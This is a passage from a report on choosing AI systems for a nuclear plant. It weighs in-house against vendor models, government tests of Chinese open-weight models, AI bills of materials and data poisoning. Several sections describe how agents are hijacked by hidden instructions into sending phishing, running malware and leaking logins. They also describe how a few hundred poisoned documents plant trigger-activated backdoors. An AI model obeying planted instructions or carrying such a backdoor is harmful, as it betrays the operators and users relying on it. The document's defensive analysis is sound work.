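Buyers also tend to confuse open-weight with open-source models. Case Lackner and Zarka use the Open Source Initiative's definition, under which anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source system for any purpose. Publishing the weights alone does not meet this definition. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model by training it further on their own examples. Case Lackner and Zarka suggest that an organisation may gain more control over a model and its training data by developing a system in-house,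 particularly from an open-source model. With most open-weight models, that control covers only the data the organisation adds.

A plant cannot realistically train a language model from scratch, because this takes enormous amounts of text and computing. Even Atomic Canyon used a national laboratory's supercomputer to train its search models. However, a competent engineer could use an ordinary workstation to train a small model that analyses vibration data.

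Operators can easily overlook AI built into other products. According to CISA and its partners, some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe state. An update to the plant's document software could also add an assistant that reads the drawings. Before ordering, the operator can ask whether the product contains a trained model, whether staff can switch it off, and whether it works without a network connection. If staff cannot switch the model off, the operator should give it the same security level as the function it can affect, even if the catalogue describes it as a minor convenience.

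### The case for and against in-house work

The main argument for in-house work is control over data, versions and location. Drawings can stay on a plant server, which also helps where national law restricts sending data abroad. The plant decides when to change the model, so a test passed in March still applies to the system in June. The plant can also keep an old version and return to it if a new one performs worse.

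The main argument against an in-house system is upkeep. Case Lackner and Zarka warn that developing an AI system is not trivial and that maintaining one could take significant resources. CISA and its partners add that models can lose accuracy as plant processes change, and that AI can be hard to connect to existing equipment because data formats and communication protocols differ. Plant staff have to notice and fix these problems. If only one engineer does this work, the plant depends on that person rather than a vendor, and the engineer could resign.

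In-house testing is also likely to be weaker than a large vendor's. Few plants could repeat, for each new model, the work described in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They reproduced two of the developer's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly. Then they tested its ability in mathematics, science, software and hacking, its resistance to 31 publicly known attacks, and its response to new attacks that an automated system devised for it.

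A plant can, however, rely on such results more easily for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. If it runs the same weights with the same settings as the government's tests, the results apply to its model. Settings can affect the results. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users, and it cautions that tests through a developer's own online service may give different results. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a plant that fine-tunes the model has to repeat at least some of the tests.

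A vendor's own scores are a weaker substitute. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had never published, so no developer could have trained on it. An operator choosing any of the five options should therefore keep some test questions of its own hidden from bidders.

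### How nuclear companies have chosen

Westinghouse, a major reactor vendor, launched its own generative AI system for the nuclear industry in 2024. Case Lackner and Zarka report that it aims to give customers access to more than 100 years of the company's proprietary knowledge. Westinghouse had a strong reason to keep the work in-house, since these documents are its main advantage over competitors. But a plant that subscribes is using a commercial product, and still has to ask which underlying model and computers the system uses.

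A plant can decide who builds a system separately from where it runs, though buyers often treat these as one decision. Diablo Canyon, for example, runs Atomic Canyon's document search on its own premises. A commercial product can provide much of the confidentiality of in-house work if the vendor offers an on-site version that works without connecting to the vendor's servers.

The opposite combination is also possible, and companies outside the nuclear sector use open-weight models this way. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and has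 paid none, which shows that a company can run open-weight models on a large scale without a contract with their maker. But Airbnb has far more software engineers than a power plant, and a bad summary of a guest complaint does little harm.

### Concentration among chip and model makers

Building a system in-house does not necessarily free a plant from the dominant makers of chips and models, as Case Lackner and Zarka warn. They seem to be right about chips. Their estimate of Nvidia's market share dates from the end of 2024 and may no longer hold, but other projects also use Nvidia hardware. In a government laboratory, CAISI ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 processors, and the American product used at the Diablo Canyon plant in California also runs on Nvidia equipment. Case Lackner and Zarka point out that such bottlenecks may leave a buyer with no alternative even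 after it has identified a security risk.

The argument is weaker for models. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told congressional investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. IANS reports that the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. There are also American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A buyer who wants the best performance has fewer options, but a document assistant may not need it. On a set of difficult science questions, CAISI measured 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 90.9 percent for Opus 4.8, a difference well within the margin of error. On CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. Finding and quoting procedures is not much like either test, but an assistant that does this has little need to write software.

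A plant that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them if the maker goes bankrupt or changes its terms, whereas it could lose access to a subscription service. The plant would still miss later versions and corrections, as it would after losing any supplier.

Models from different makers may still have a common origin. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that the companies extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models including Claude, GPT and Gemini. If this is true, and a plant uses a Qwen model to check the answers of a GPT-based assistant, the check may be less independent than the two brand names suggest, because both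 models could make the same mistake.

The concentration argument hardly applies to small predictive models. A vibration model, for example, needs no purchased language model and can usually run on an ordinary processor. Its developers depend instead on sensor makers and free software libraries.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so an operator that builds its own language system soon has to decide whether to use one. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China jointly reported that American companies already use these models widely, and that much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They attribute the wide use to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best, and conclude that the United States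 has no competitive open-weight alternative at a similar price and performance. They also looked into how the models were trained and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A plant could therefore buy a document assistant from a local vendor without learning that a Chinese model generates the answers.

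*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, requiring a standard for where models come from, and building American open-weight models.

#### What the government tests measured

The most relevant measurements for a document assistant concern hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those using leading American models.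 In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

By July 2026, results for another Chinese developer's model, GLM-5.2, looked different. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI placed in emails, calendar entries and documents succeeded. The model appeared to resist attacks devised specifically for it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models. This comparison covered only one attacker task and one route of attack. CAISI also tested the American models with the extra filters their makers provide, so the filters may account for some of their advantage. A plant could add its own filters, but it would have to maintain them.

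The 12-fold figure therefore applies to one DeepSeek model in 2025 and cannot be generalised to all Chinese models. An operator would do better to look up results for the exact model and version it is considering.

Open-weight models have also come closer to the leading closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI judged it only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026, trailed the American frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched the overall ability of an American model from the previous December.

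None of these results shows whether a model contains a backdoor. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covered capability, hijacking and safeguards. Searching for hidden triggers is a different and much harder test. The House chairs write that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is plausible, but it holds for any model whose training the buyer cannot examine, including American ones. A model's origin may change how likely an operator thinks a backdoor is, but it does not make a backdoor easier to find.

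#### Claims about intent

Claims about what the Chinese government or Chinese companies want rest on a different kind of evidence. The chairs describe open-weight publishing as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state academy researchers who wrote of creating lasting dependence on Chinese technology. These texts show that officials and state researchers consider dependence useful, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular weights file. NSA, CISA and FBI also write that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", an intelligence judgement that outsiders cannot check.

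The measurements also have a political context. NIST published its DeepSeek results with a statement by the US Commerce Secretary, who called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking rates may be sound, but they do not by themselves support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

Chinese media objected to the inquiry before the chairs published their findings. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers. In the same newspaper, Gao and Huang's *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (2026) argues that American warnings spread fear and will probably damage American innovation and competitiveness. The point about costs deserves attention, since the chairs themselves say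 that price drives adoption. The inquiry may also be partly politically motivated, but that would not change the measured hijacking rates.

After publication, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the chairs. Smalley quotes his prediction that companies and utilities will ignore security to reduce their initial costs. An operator is less likely to ignore it if it has graded its application and set its requirements before asking for prices.

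#### What this means for a plant

The House report combines the risk of using a Chinese model with the risk of being attacked by someone who uses one, but an operator should consider them separately. The chairs mention recent break-ins at South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. CAISI found that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, scored 32 percent on a test of building software exploits, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. Any attacker can download these models, so refusing to install them does not make a plant safer from such attacks.

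For the plant's own use, the risk to user data depends heavily on where the model is hosted. According to IANS, the committees accept that this data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model on American servers. The risk is smaller still on a plant server without an outside connection. The model could still give manipulated answers, and the downloaded files could still contain malicious code.

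An American operator also has to consider regulation. A recommendation to bar Chinese models from critical infrastructure is not binding, but a plant would not want to start a long qualification process for a model it may soon have to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and a nuclear plant would probably need longer because it approves changes more slowly. Unless the Chinese model is clearly better at the plant's own tasks, an American operator has good reason to choose another one. Operators in other countries may decide differently, and some may worry about depending on American suppliers for much the same reasons.

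### Working out the choice for the document assistant

The plant has four main requirements for the document assistant. The plant must keep control of its drawings, the version must stay fixed between tests, the plant must be able to replace the language model without rebuilding the rest of the system, and its staff must be able to keep the system running.

The first requirement counts against a hosted subscription, although suitable cloud safeguards might make one acceptable for less sensitive documents. Training a language model from scratch would cost too much and require skills the plant lacks. The remaining options are a vendor's product installed on a plant server and the plant's own system built on an open-weight model.

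Cost can help decide between them. The break-even point, after which an in-house system becomes cheaper than a subscription, is:

months = upfront cost ÷ (monthly fee − monthly running cost)

Suppose the plant has 800 users and a hosted assistant costs $50 per user per month, or $40,000 a month in total. Building its own assistant would cost $600,000 upfront, with $250,000 for servers and $350,000 for preparing documents, writing software and testing. Running it would cost $25,000 a month, with $5,000 for power, spares and support and $20,000 for a specialist. These amounts are assumptions that a plant would replace with current quotations.

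| Case | Upfront cost | Monthly fee | Monthly running cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $600,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | 40 months |
| Plant forgets to count the specialist | $600,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | 17 months |
| Vendor lowers its price by a quarter | $600,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | 120 months |
| Plant needs a second specialist | $600,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | Never |
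| Four plants share one design | $1,200,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 | 12 months |

If the servers last five years, the plant never recovers its money if break-even takes more than 60 months. The result depends heavily on staff costs, which are easy to leave out when the specialist is already on the payroll. A model with free weights also costs money to run. In NIST's 2025 comparison, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

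The plant has already ruled out the hosted subscription for sensitive drawings, so it is fairer to compare the plant's own system with the vendor's product installed on site, which also needs a server. Suppose the servers, installation and testing for the vendor's product cost $300,000, and running it costs $30,000 a month: $20,000 for the licence, $5,000 for power and spares, and $5,000 for a part-time administrator. The plant's own system costs $300,000 more upfront but $5,000 less a month, so it breaks even after 60 months, just as the servers need replacing.

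With these figures, a single plant has no financial reason to build its own assistant, and the difficulty of keeping a specialist is another reason not to. It would probably do best to run the vendor's product on site, if the vendor names the underlying model, lets the plant decide when to update, and allows it to take its document index elsewhere. A company with four plants has a much better case for building its own, because it can spread the cost and employ two or three specialists who cover for one another.

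Whichever system it chooses, the plant should limit what the assistant can do. The hijacked agents in NIST's simulation could send emails and run programs. An attacker using hidden instructions can do much less with an assistant that can only read approved documents and display text, although the assistant could still be tricked into giving a wrong answer.

### Why the pump monitor may come out differently

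Data on failures is scarce for the pump monitor. If the plant has 12 cooling-water pumps and each suffers a serious bearing fault once in ten years, the plant will have records of about 12 faults after a decade. Keeping all of them for testing would leave none for training. Even if the model caught every one, it could still miss as many as 22 percent of future faults, at the usual 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22).

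A vendor with records from 50 similar plants might have data on 600 faults. If a model caught all 600 in a test, the same calculation would put its miss rate at no more than 0.5 percent. In practice, the vendor would use most of them for training, but it could still test far more thoroughly than the plant. If the other pumps really are similar and nobody has altered the records, this is a strong argument for a vendor-adapted monitor. Confidentiality is also less of a concern than it would be with drawings, because old vibration readings are less sensitive.

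The plant can still build a simple monitoring model in-house. It has few failure records but millions of healthy readings, since twelve pumps measured once a minute produce about 6.3 million readings a year. An engineer can use the healthy readings to train a small model to recognise normal vibration and report departures from it. Such a model cannot identify which part is failing or predict how long it will last, and it may raise more false alarms than the vendor's. But it needs no failure records from other plants, no language model and probably no specialised processor.

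The plant could therefore buy the adapted monitor and run its own simple model beside it. If the vendor's training data caused the monitor to ignore one pattern of bearing wear, the plant's model might still detect the change in the pump's vibration. However, both models would read the same sensors, so a transmitter that sent false readings could cause errors in both, and the technician would still have to make the rounds with the handheld meter.

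## Listing the components: bills of materials for AI

An operator that wants to trace a supplier, or find out whether two instruments contain the same chip, first needs the names of the parts. A bill of materials lists them in machine-readable form, along with each component's version, maker and dependencies. A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers programs and libraries, and a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) covers chips and boards. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets.

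### The seven clusters of the G7 list

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It fills in an outline from the year before, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new document has 50 elements in seven clusters:

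| Cluster | Elements | Question it answers | Example for the pump monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote this list, when and with which tool? | Vendor's name, signature and date |
| System | 9 | What does the whole product consist of, and where do its data go? | Readings come in from the plant database, alerts go to a screen |
| Models | 13 | Exactly which model is this, and how did it come about? | Version, hash and parent of the fault-prediction model |
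| Datasets | 10 | Which data did the developers use, and where did they get them? | Failure records from other plants |
| Infrastructure | 2 | What software and hardware does the system need to run? | Libraries, firmware, plant server |
| Security properties | 4 | How has the producer protected the system, and where does it publish known flaws? | Access controls, address of the vendor's security notices |
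| Performance indicators | 2 | How well does the system resist manipulation, and how reliably does it run? | Robustness test results, hours out of service |

A plant can check some clusters more easily than others. Staff can compare a model's listed hash with the delivered file, but a line such as "access controls in place" is only the vendor's description of its own work.

The working group considered including a system's autonomy in the bill of materials but decided against it, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. If the vendor gave the pump monitor the power to trip pumps, the bill might therefore show only a new data flow to a controller. The operator should add a line for autonomy, since the security level depends heavily on it.

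The plant also has to write part of the list for the document assistant. The vendor can list the language model and the search software, but only the plant knows which procedures and drawings it has put in the index, and which revision of each.

### Software lists, hardware lists and file formats

The G7 elements supplement an ordinary software bill of materials. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency issued in July with 17 partner organisations. It replaces a US document from 2021 and raises the number of data fields from 7 to 17. Nine fields describe the list itself, and the other eight describe each component: its producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

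CISA and its partners also expect a list to include the components of components, though they set no minimum depth, and they want a new list with every software version. Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A buyer can negotiate for withheld information, but cannot get a quick answer by pressing a supplier who does not know who made a component.

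The July document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list. It also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code, which a supplier might take to include weights and training data. A plant that asks only for an SBOM could therefore receive an accurate list of the pump monitor's libraries with no entry for its model.

For hardware, the G7 list has a single element, a link to an HBOM if one exists. That HBOM describes the equipment that runs the AI system, so it would include the pump monitor's server but probably not the vibration transmitter. To find out whether the transmitter and the technician's handheld meter use the same sensor chip, the plant has to ask both manufacturers for their component lists.

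Most suppliers will deliver a software or AI list in either CycloneDX, maintained by the OWASP Foundation (a software security non-profit), or SPDX, maintained by the Linux Foundation. People and programs can read both formats, which have fields for models and datasets. CISA and its partners advise organisations to accept any widely used format, but a plant should ask for the original file and not a conversion. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026), a study of lists in public code collections, found that none of the 2,891 lists converted from CycloneDX to SPDX contained usable information on how the components depended on each other.

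### An example entry

The vendor's entry for the pump monitor's model might look like this, with invented names and values:

| Field | Entry | What the plant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Example Pump Analytics Ltd | Look into the company and know whom to ask |
| Name and version | Bearing-fault model 3.2.0 | Tell whether a warning concerns this release |
| Hash (SHA-256 method) | 9f2c…71ab, shortened from 64 characters | Confirm that the delivered file is the listed one |
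| Parent model | General vibration model 1.4, from a university laboratory | Find out whether a fault in the parent carries over |
| Datasets | Failure records from 50 plants, release 6; this plant's readings, 2023–2025 | Trace who handled the records |
| Licence | Commercial, one site; parent model under an open-source licence | Confirm that it may use and keep the model |

Suppose researchers discover a year later that general vibration model 1.4 contains a backdoor. The plant searches its lists for that name, finds the monitor and calls the vendor. If the vendor had left the parent model out, the search would find nothing, and the plant might conclude that it was safe. The hash would still match because nobody has changed the file since delivery, so checking it would not reveal the backdoor.

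The G7 list has no separate element for the parent model. It puts a model's ancestry in the general description, where a search program may miss it. A plant can ask the vendor to also record the parent as a dependency, which the G7 definition of dependencies allows.

An incomplete version number causes a different problem. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked up setuptools, a common Python library, in a public vulnerability database. The database returned two vulnerabilities when given the exact version and six without it, and a user could not tell which of the six mattered.

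### How complete and accurate the lists are

A vendor that builds on a public model can pass on only what the model's publisher has documented, which is often little. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic generator to produce bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. On the generator's completeness scale of 0 to 100, the bills averaged 54.31 and none exceeded 68.7. All gave a name and version, but only 73 percent gave a licence, 39 percent a dataset and 17 percent any technical limitations. Almost all had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

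Some of these gaps come from the generator. It found no evaluation metrics for any of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports them in over 90 percent of 100 model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models. But *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports no evaluation information for about 74 percent of 500 models inspected by hand. The samples differ, but either result means that the generator missed information that was there.

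Less popular models seem to have poorer records. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 Hugging Face models with no minimum number of downloads, and only 7.1 percent name a training dataset. A parent model is named by 29.6 percent, although many of the others may not have one. The same study found no licence file for 93.4 percent of 6,664 models, so a list may name a licence whose text is not included with the model. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), about a third of some two million models have no model card, and half of the existing cards are shorter than about 240 words.

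Automation can fill some of the gaps. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a 2024 trial at a large software company in which web sources supplied 40 percent of the fields for other companies' models. *AIGen* (2026) used a language model to draft 124 fields for eight small projects, and its developers rated 91 percent of them perfect or good. The other 9 percent are a concern for a safety-critical facility, because a plausible but wrong dataset name can do more harm than a blank. Recording the facts during training seems better. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that does this. On a computer with one ordinary graphics card, writing the bill of materials took about the same short time however long the training lasted.

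Ordinary software lists have been around for longer, but they also contain many errors. Bhuiyan and colleagues generated lists for 10,000 software projects with four common tools, then worked out the true components of 600 projects in three programming languages. The table shows the tool that found components most accurately in each language:

| Language | Listed components that were correct | True components that the tool found | Correct versions among those found |
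|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Java | 79.3% | 98.4% | 95.6% |
| JavaScript | 88.2% | 86.7% | 90.4% |

Python, the language of much AI software, did worst, partly because Python programmers often name a library without specifying its version. The JavaScript projects all had a lockfile, which records the exact versions installed. A plant can ask its vendor for the equivalent.

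Different tools also produce very different lists. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools on 3,287 projects, producing 55,444 lists. On average the tools agreed on only 7.84 to 12.77 percent of packages, depending on the programming language, and fewer than 20 percent of licences were correct. The problems remained when the researchers repeated the test a year later, and the tools' output often differed from that of their own earlier versions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) traces such differences to ambiguous specifications, and notes that some tools list libraries a program declares but never uses.

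Many lists also lack information on how components are connected. Of the 77,092 readable lists that Zięba-Kozarzewski examined, 52.9 percent had no dependency information. A single automated project had produced almost half of the collection, but the share was still 42.3 percent without it. CycloneDX lets authors declare whether a list is complete, but only 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files did so.

Missing connections can mislead software that ranks vulnerabilities. In a test with 18 lists, one such program treated a component as unreachable if the list showed no path to it, and so dismissed 5 of 14 instances of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, including Log4Shell. CISA and its partners write that a buyer should be able to rule out a new vulnerability if the list does not contain the affected component. That works only if the list is complete, and even the best of the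 four tools missed about a third of the components in a typical Python project.

### Why suppliers withhold information

Some suppliers leave fields blank because they do not know the answer, and others because they do not want to disclose it. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, says that many of the largest commercial model makers treat training data and model ancestry as trade secrets. Buyers therefore get the least information about some of the most widely used models. A plant might receive a full list of the software libraries in its document assistant but no information about the texts used to train the language model.

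Vendors' costs also rise if each customer asks for different fields, because they have to prepare the same facts several times. Friedman and Leiserson expect companies to fight premature requirements for this reason. In their memo, they also find the G7 list too loose to settle what a buyer can expect. The G7 agencies call their minimum elements "not mandatory", and some, such as security controls, are so open-ended that two vendors could fill them in quite differently. Friedman and Leiserson also criticize the agencies for drafting the list without broad participation from industry and other users. They present the US government's work on software lists, much of which Friedman led, as the better model.

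The memo proposes working on supply and demand together. On the supply side, a neutral non-profit organisation would bring model makers, customers, researchers and governments together to agree on a smaller set of fields. The memo suggests starting with 21 fields (12 for datasets and 9 for models). It describes names, versions and direct suppliers as fairly easy to provide. A dataset's original sources, country of origin and processing history are harder, because the supplier may not know them or may have no standard way to describe them. If a supplier cannot or will not fill in a field, the list should record the gap.

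Governments and large customers would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory and answer questions from it, and would later require a full AIBOM. The memo's model legislation gives officials 540 days to decide which fields an AIBOM should contain and another 180 days to begin adding them to purchasing rules.

The internal inventory is a sensible compromise for trade secrets. A plant could ask whether a model derives from general vibration model 1.4 and get a yes or no without seeing the full ancestry. But it would have to know what to ask and trust the answer. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that self-attestation against vague requirements may give suppliers too little reason to collect good data, and suggest outside certification and existing law on false claims as partial remedies. A nuclear plant would also depend on the supplier still existing and responding when a problem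 emerges, perhaps ten years after the purchase.

### From a delivered list to a decision

The operator should ask for the list before choosing a product, while bidders still have a reason to cooperate. The request should cover software, models and datasets in CycloneDX or SPDX, with an HBOM for any server the vendor supplies. The operator should also ask at which stage the vendor generated the list. A list made from source code may differ from what the vendor packaged, so one made from the build or the finished package is usually more useful.

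When the list arrives, staff verify its digital signature. A valid signature does not show that the list is accurate, since a vendor can sign a list that omits a component by mistake or on purpose. CISA and its partners do not include accuracy and completeness in their minimum elements, and they suggest that buyers use other tools to look for unlisted components.

The plant therefore scans the delivered files and compares the results with the list. It should use a different tool from the vendor's, because the same tool would probably repeat the same omissions. It should also scan later releases with the same version of one scanner, so that any differences between scans come from the product, not the scanner.

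Suppose the vendor lists 180 software components for the pump monitor. The scan finds 172 of them and 9 that are not on the list. Six of the 9 are listed libraries under other names, which also explains 6 of the 8 that the scan seemed to miss. The monitor's software may declare the other two but not use them. The three remaining unlisted components are two harmless formatting libraries and a remote-support program that the vendor's engineers forgot to remove. The plant has the vendor remove the program and issue a corrected list.

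A clean comparison would not have proved the product safe. Many scanners take a file's name from the file itself, and *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites research showing that attackers could exploit this to manipulate a list. A component with the right name and version can also contain an undiscovered flaw.

To check the model, staff compute the hash of its weights file and compare it with the listed value. This takes little time, but a match does not show which data trained the model. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a more trustworthy type of AI bill of materials, argues that existing lists offer no established way to verify where a dataset came from. If the vendor names 50 plants as the source of its failure records, the operator relies on the vendor's claim until it looks at the data or asks some of those plants.

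Staff then record every gap, with the supplier's reason and the name of the person who decides what to do about it. Neither the G7 list nor CISA's document links its fields to the IAEA security levels, so each operator has to set its own limits. These would be reasonable for the two example systems and for the version of the monitor that trips pumps:

| Gap in the list | Document assistant (level 4) | Pump monitor (level 3) | Monitor that trips pumps (level 2) |
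|---|---|---|---|
| No hash for the weights | Do not install | Do not install | Do not install |
| Library versions missing | Fill in from the plant's scan | Fill in and have the vendor confirm | Return the list to the vendor |
| Parent model or training data not disclosed | Accept if staff work from the official procedure | Accept if a separate alarm would catch the same wear in time | Reject unless an interlock limits the harm |
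| Outside data flows not described | Reject unless the server has no outside connection | Accept only if the plant blocks outside connections | Reject |

The first row is the same for every level because any vendor can compute a hash in minutes, and a refusal gives the plant reason to doubt the rest of the list. The third row follows the rule for tracing suppliers, so a gap is acceptable only while an independent safeguard covers it.

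## Checking the origin and integrity of data

A bill of materials can correctly identify the dataset used to build a model, but this does not show that the data is sound. Someone may have changed the records before the supplier received them, without the supplier noticing. The operator therefore needs to know who could have altered the data before it reached the system, and who could copy it, since some of the data would help an attacker plan a break-in or sabotage.

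### Four kinds of data

An AI system depends on what its supplier trained it on, what the operator adds, what it reads in use, and what it stores or sends back. Different people have access to each:

| Data | Examples | Who could alter it | Who could copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's training data | Failure records from other plants; web text behind the language model | Original sources, data sellers, supplier's engineers; for web text, almost anyone who can post online | Supplier and its contractors; to some extent, anyone who can query the model |
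| Data the operator adds | Past vibration readings, repair records, procedures, drawings | Technicians, archive administrators, contractors | The same people, and any vendor that receives the data |
| Data read in use | Live readings; staff questions and the documents that answer them | Anyone who can reach the sensor, the network or the document store | Network and system administrators, outside host if there is one |
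| Data stored or sent back | Alerts, question logs, error reports, readings for retraining | System administrators, vendor's support staff | Vendor, its subcontractors, backup provider |

Operating data can become training data. A false reading from a pump normally affects one prediction, but if the vendor retrains the monitoring model on that reading, it can affect every later version. CISA and its partners advise operators to control who may view or change plant data, and to find out how AI vendors access and use it. They also recommend sending data out of the operational technology (OT) network to the AI system, so that it needs no permanent access to the network.

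### How data poisoning works

Training software treats the labels in its data as correct. If readings from a worn bearing are wrongly labelled "healthy", each training step on them adjusts the weights so that the model is less likely to raise an alarm for such readings.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general, a targeted attack causes errors in particular cases, and a backdoor attack causes errors when a trigger is present. After an untargeted attack, a pump monitor would probably do badly in ordinary tests, but the other two kinds of attack can leave its test results almost unchanged.

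*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a targeted attack on a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. Altering at most 0.5 percent of the training data was enough for the attack, and the paper proves that overall accuracy cannot reliably reveal an attack on a rare class. Serious pump faults are also rare. If a test of the pump monitor contains 10,000 readings and 50 of them show one pattern of bearing wear, a model that misses all 50 and gets everything else right still scores 99.5 percent. The operator should therefore ask for separate results for each type of fault.

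### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison the model. This would protect large language models, since even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, a team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

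The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text. One likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

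In fine-tuning, which is closer to what a plant or its vendor might do, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The team taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the set contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the full training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a smaller experiment, about 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor to below 30 percent. But those examples taught the model to answer in English, the behavior the backdoor disrupted, and a defender who does not know what a backdoor does cannot choose corrective examples as well.

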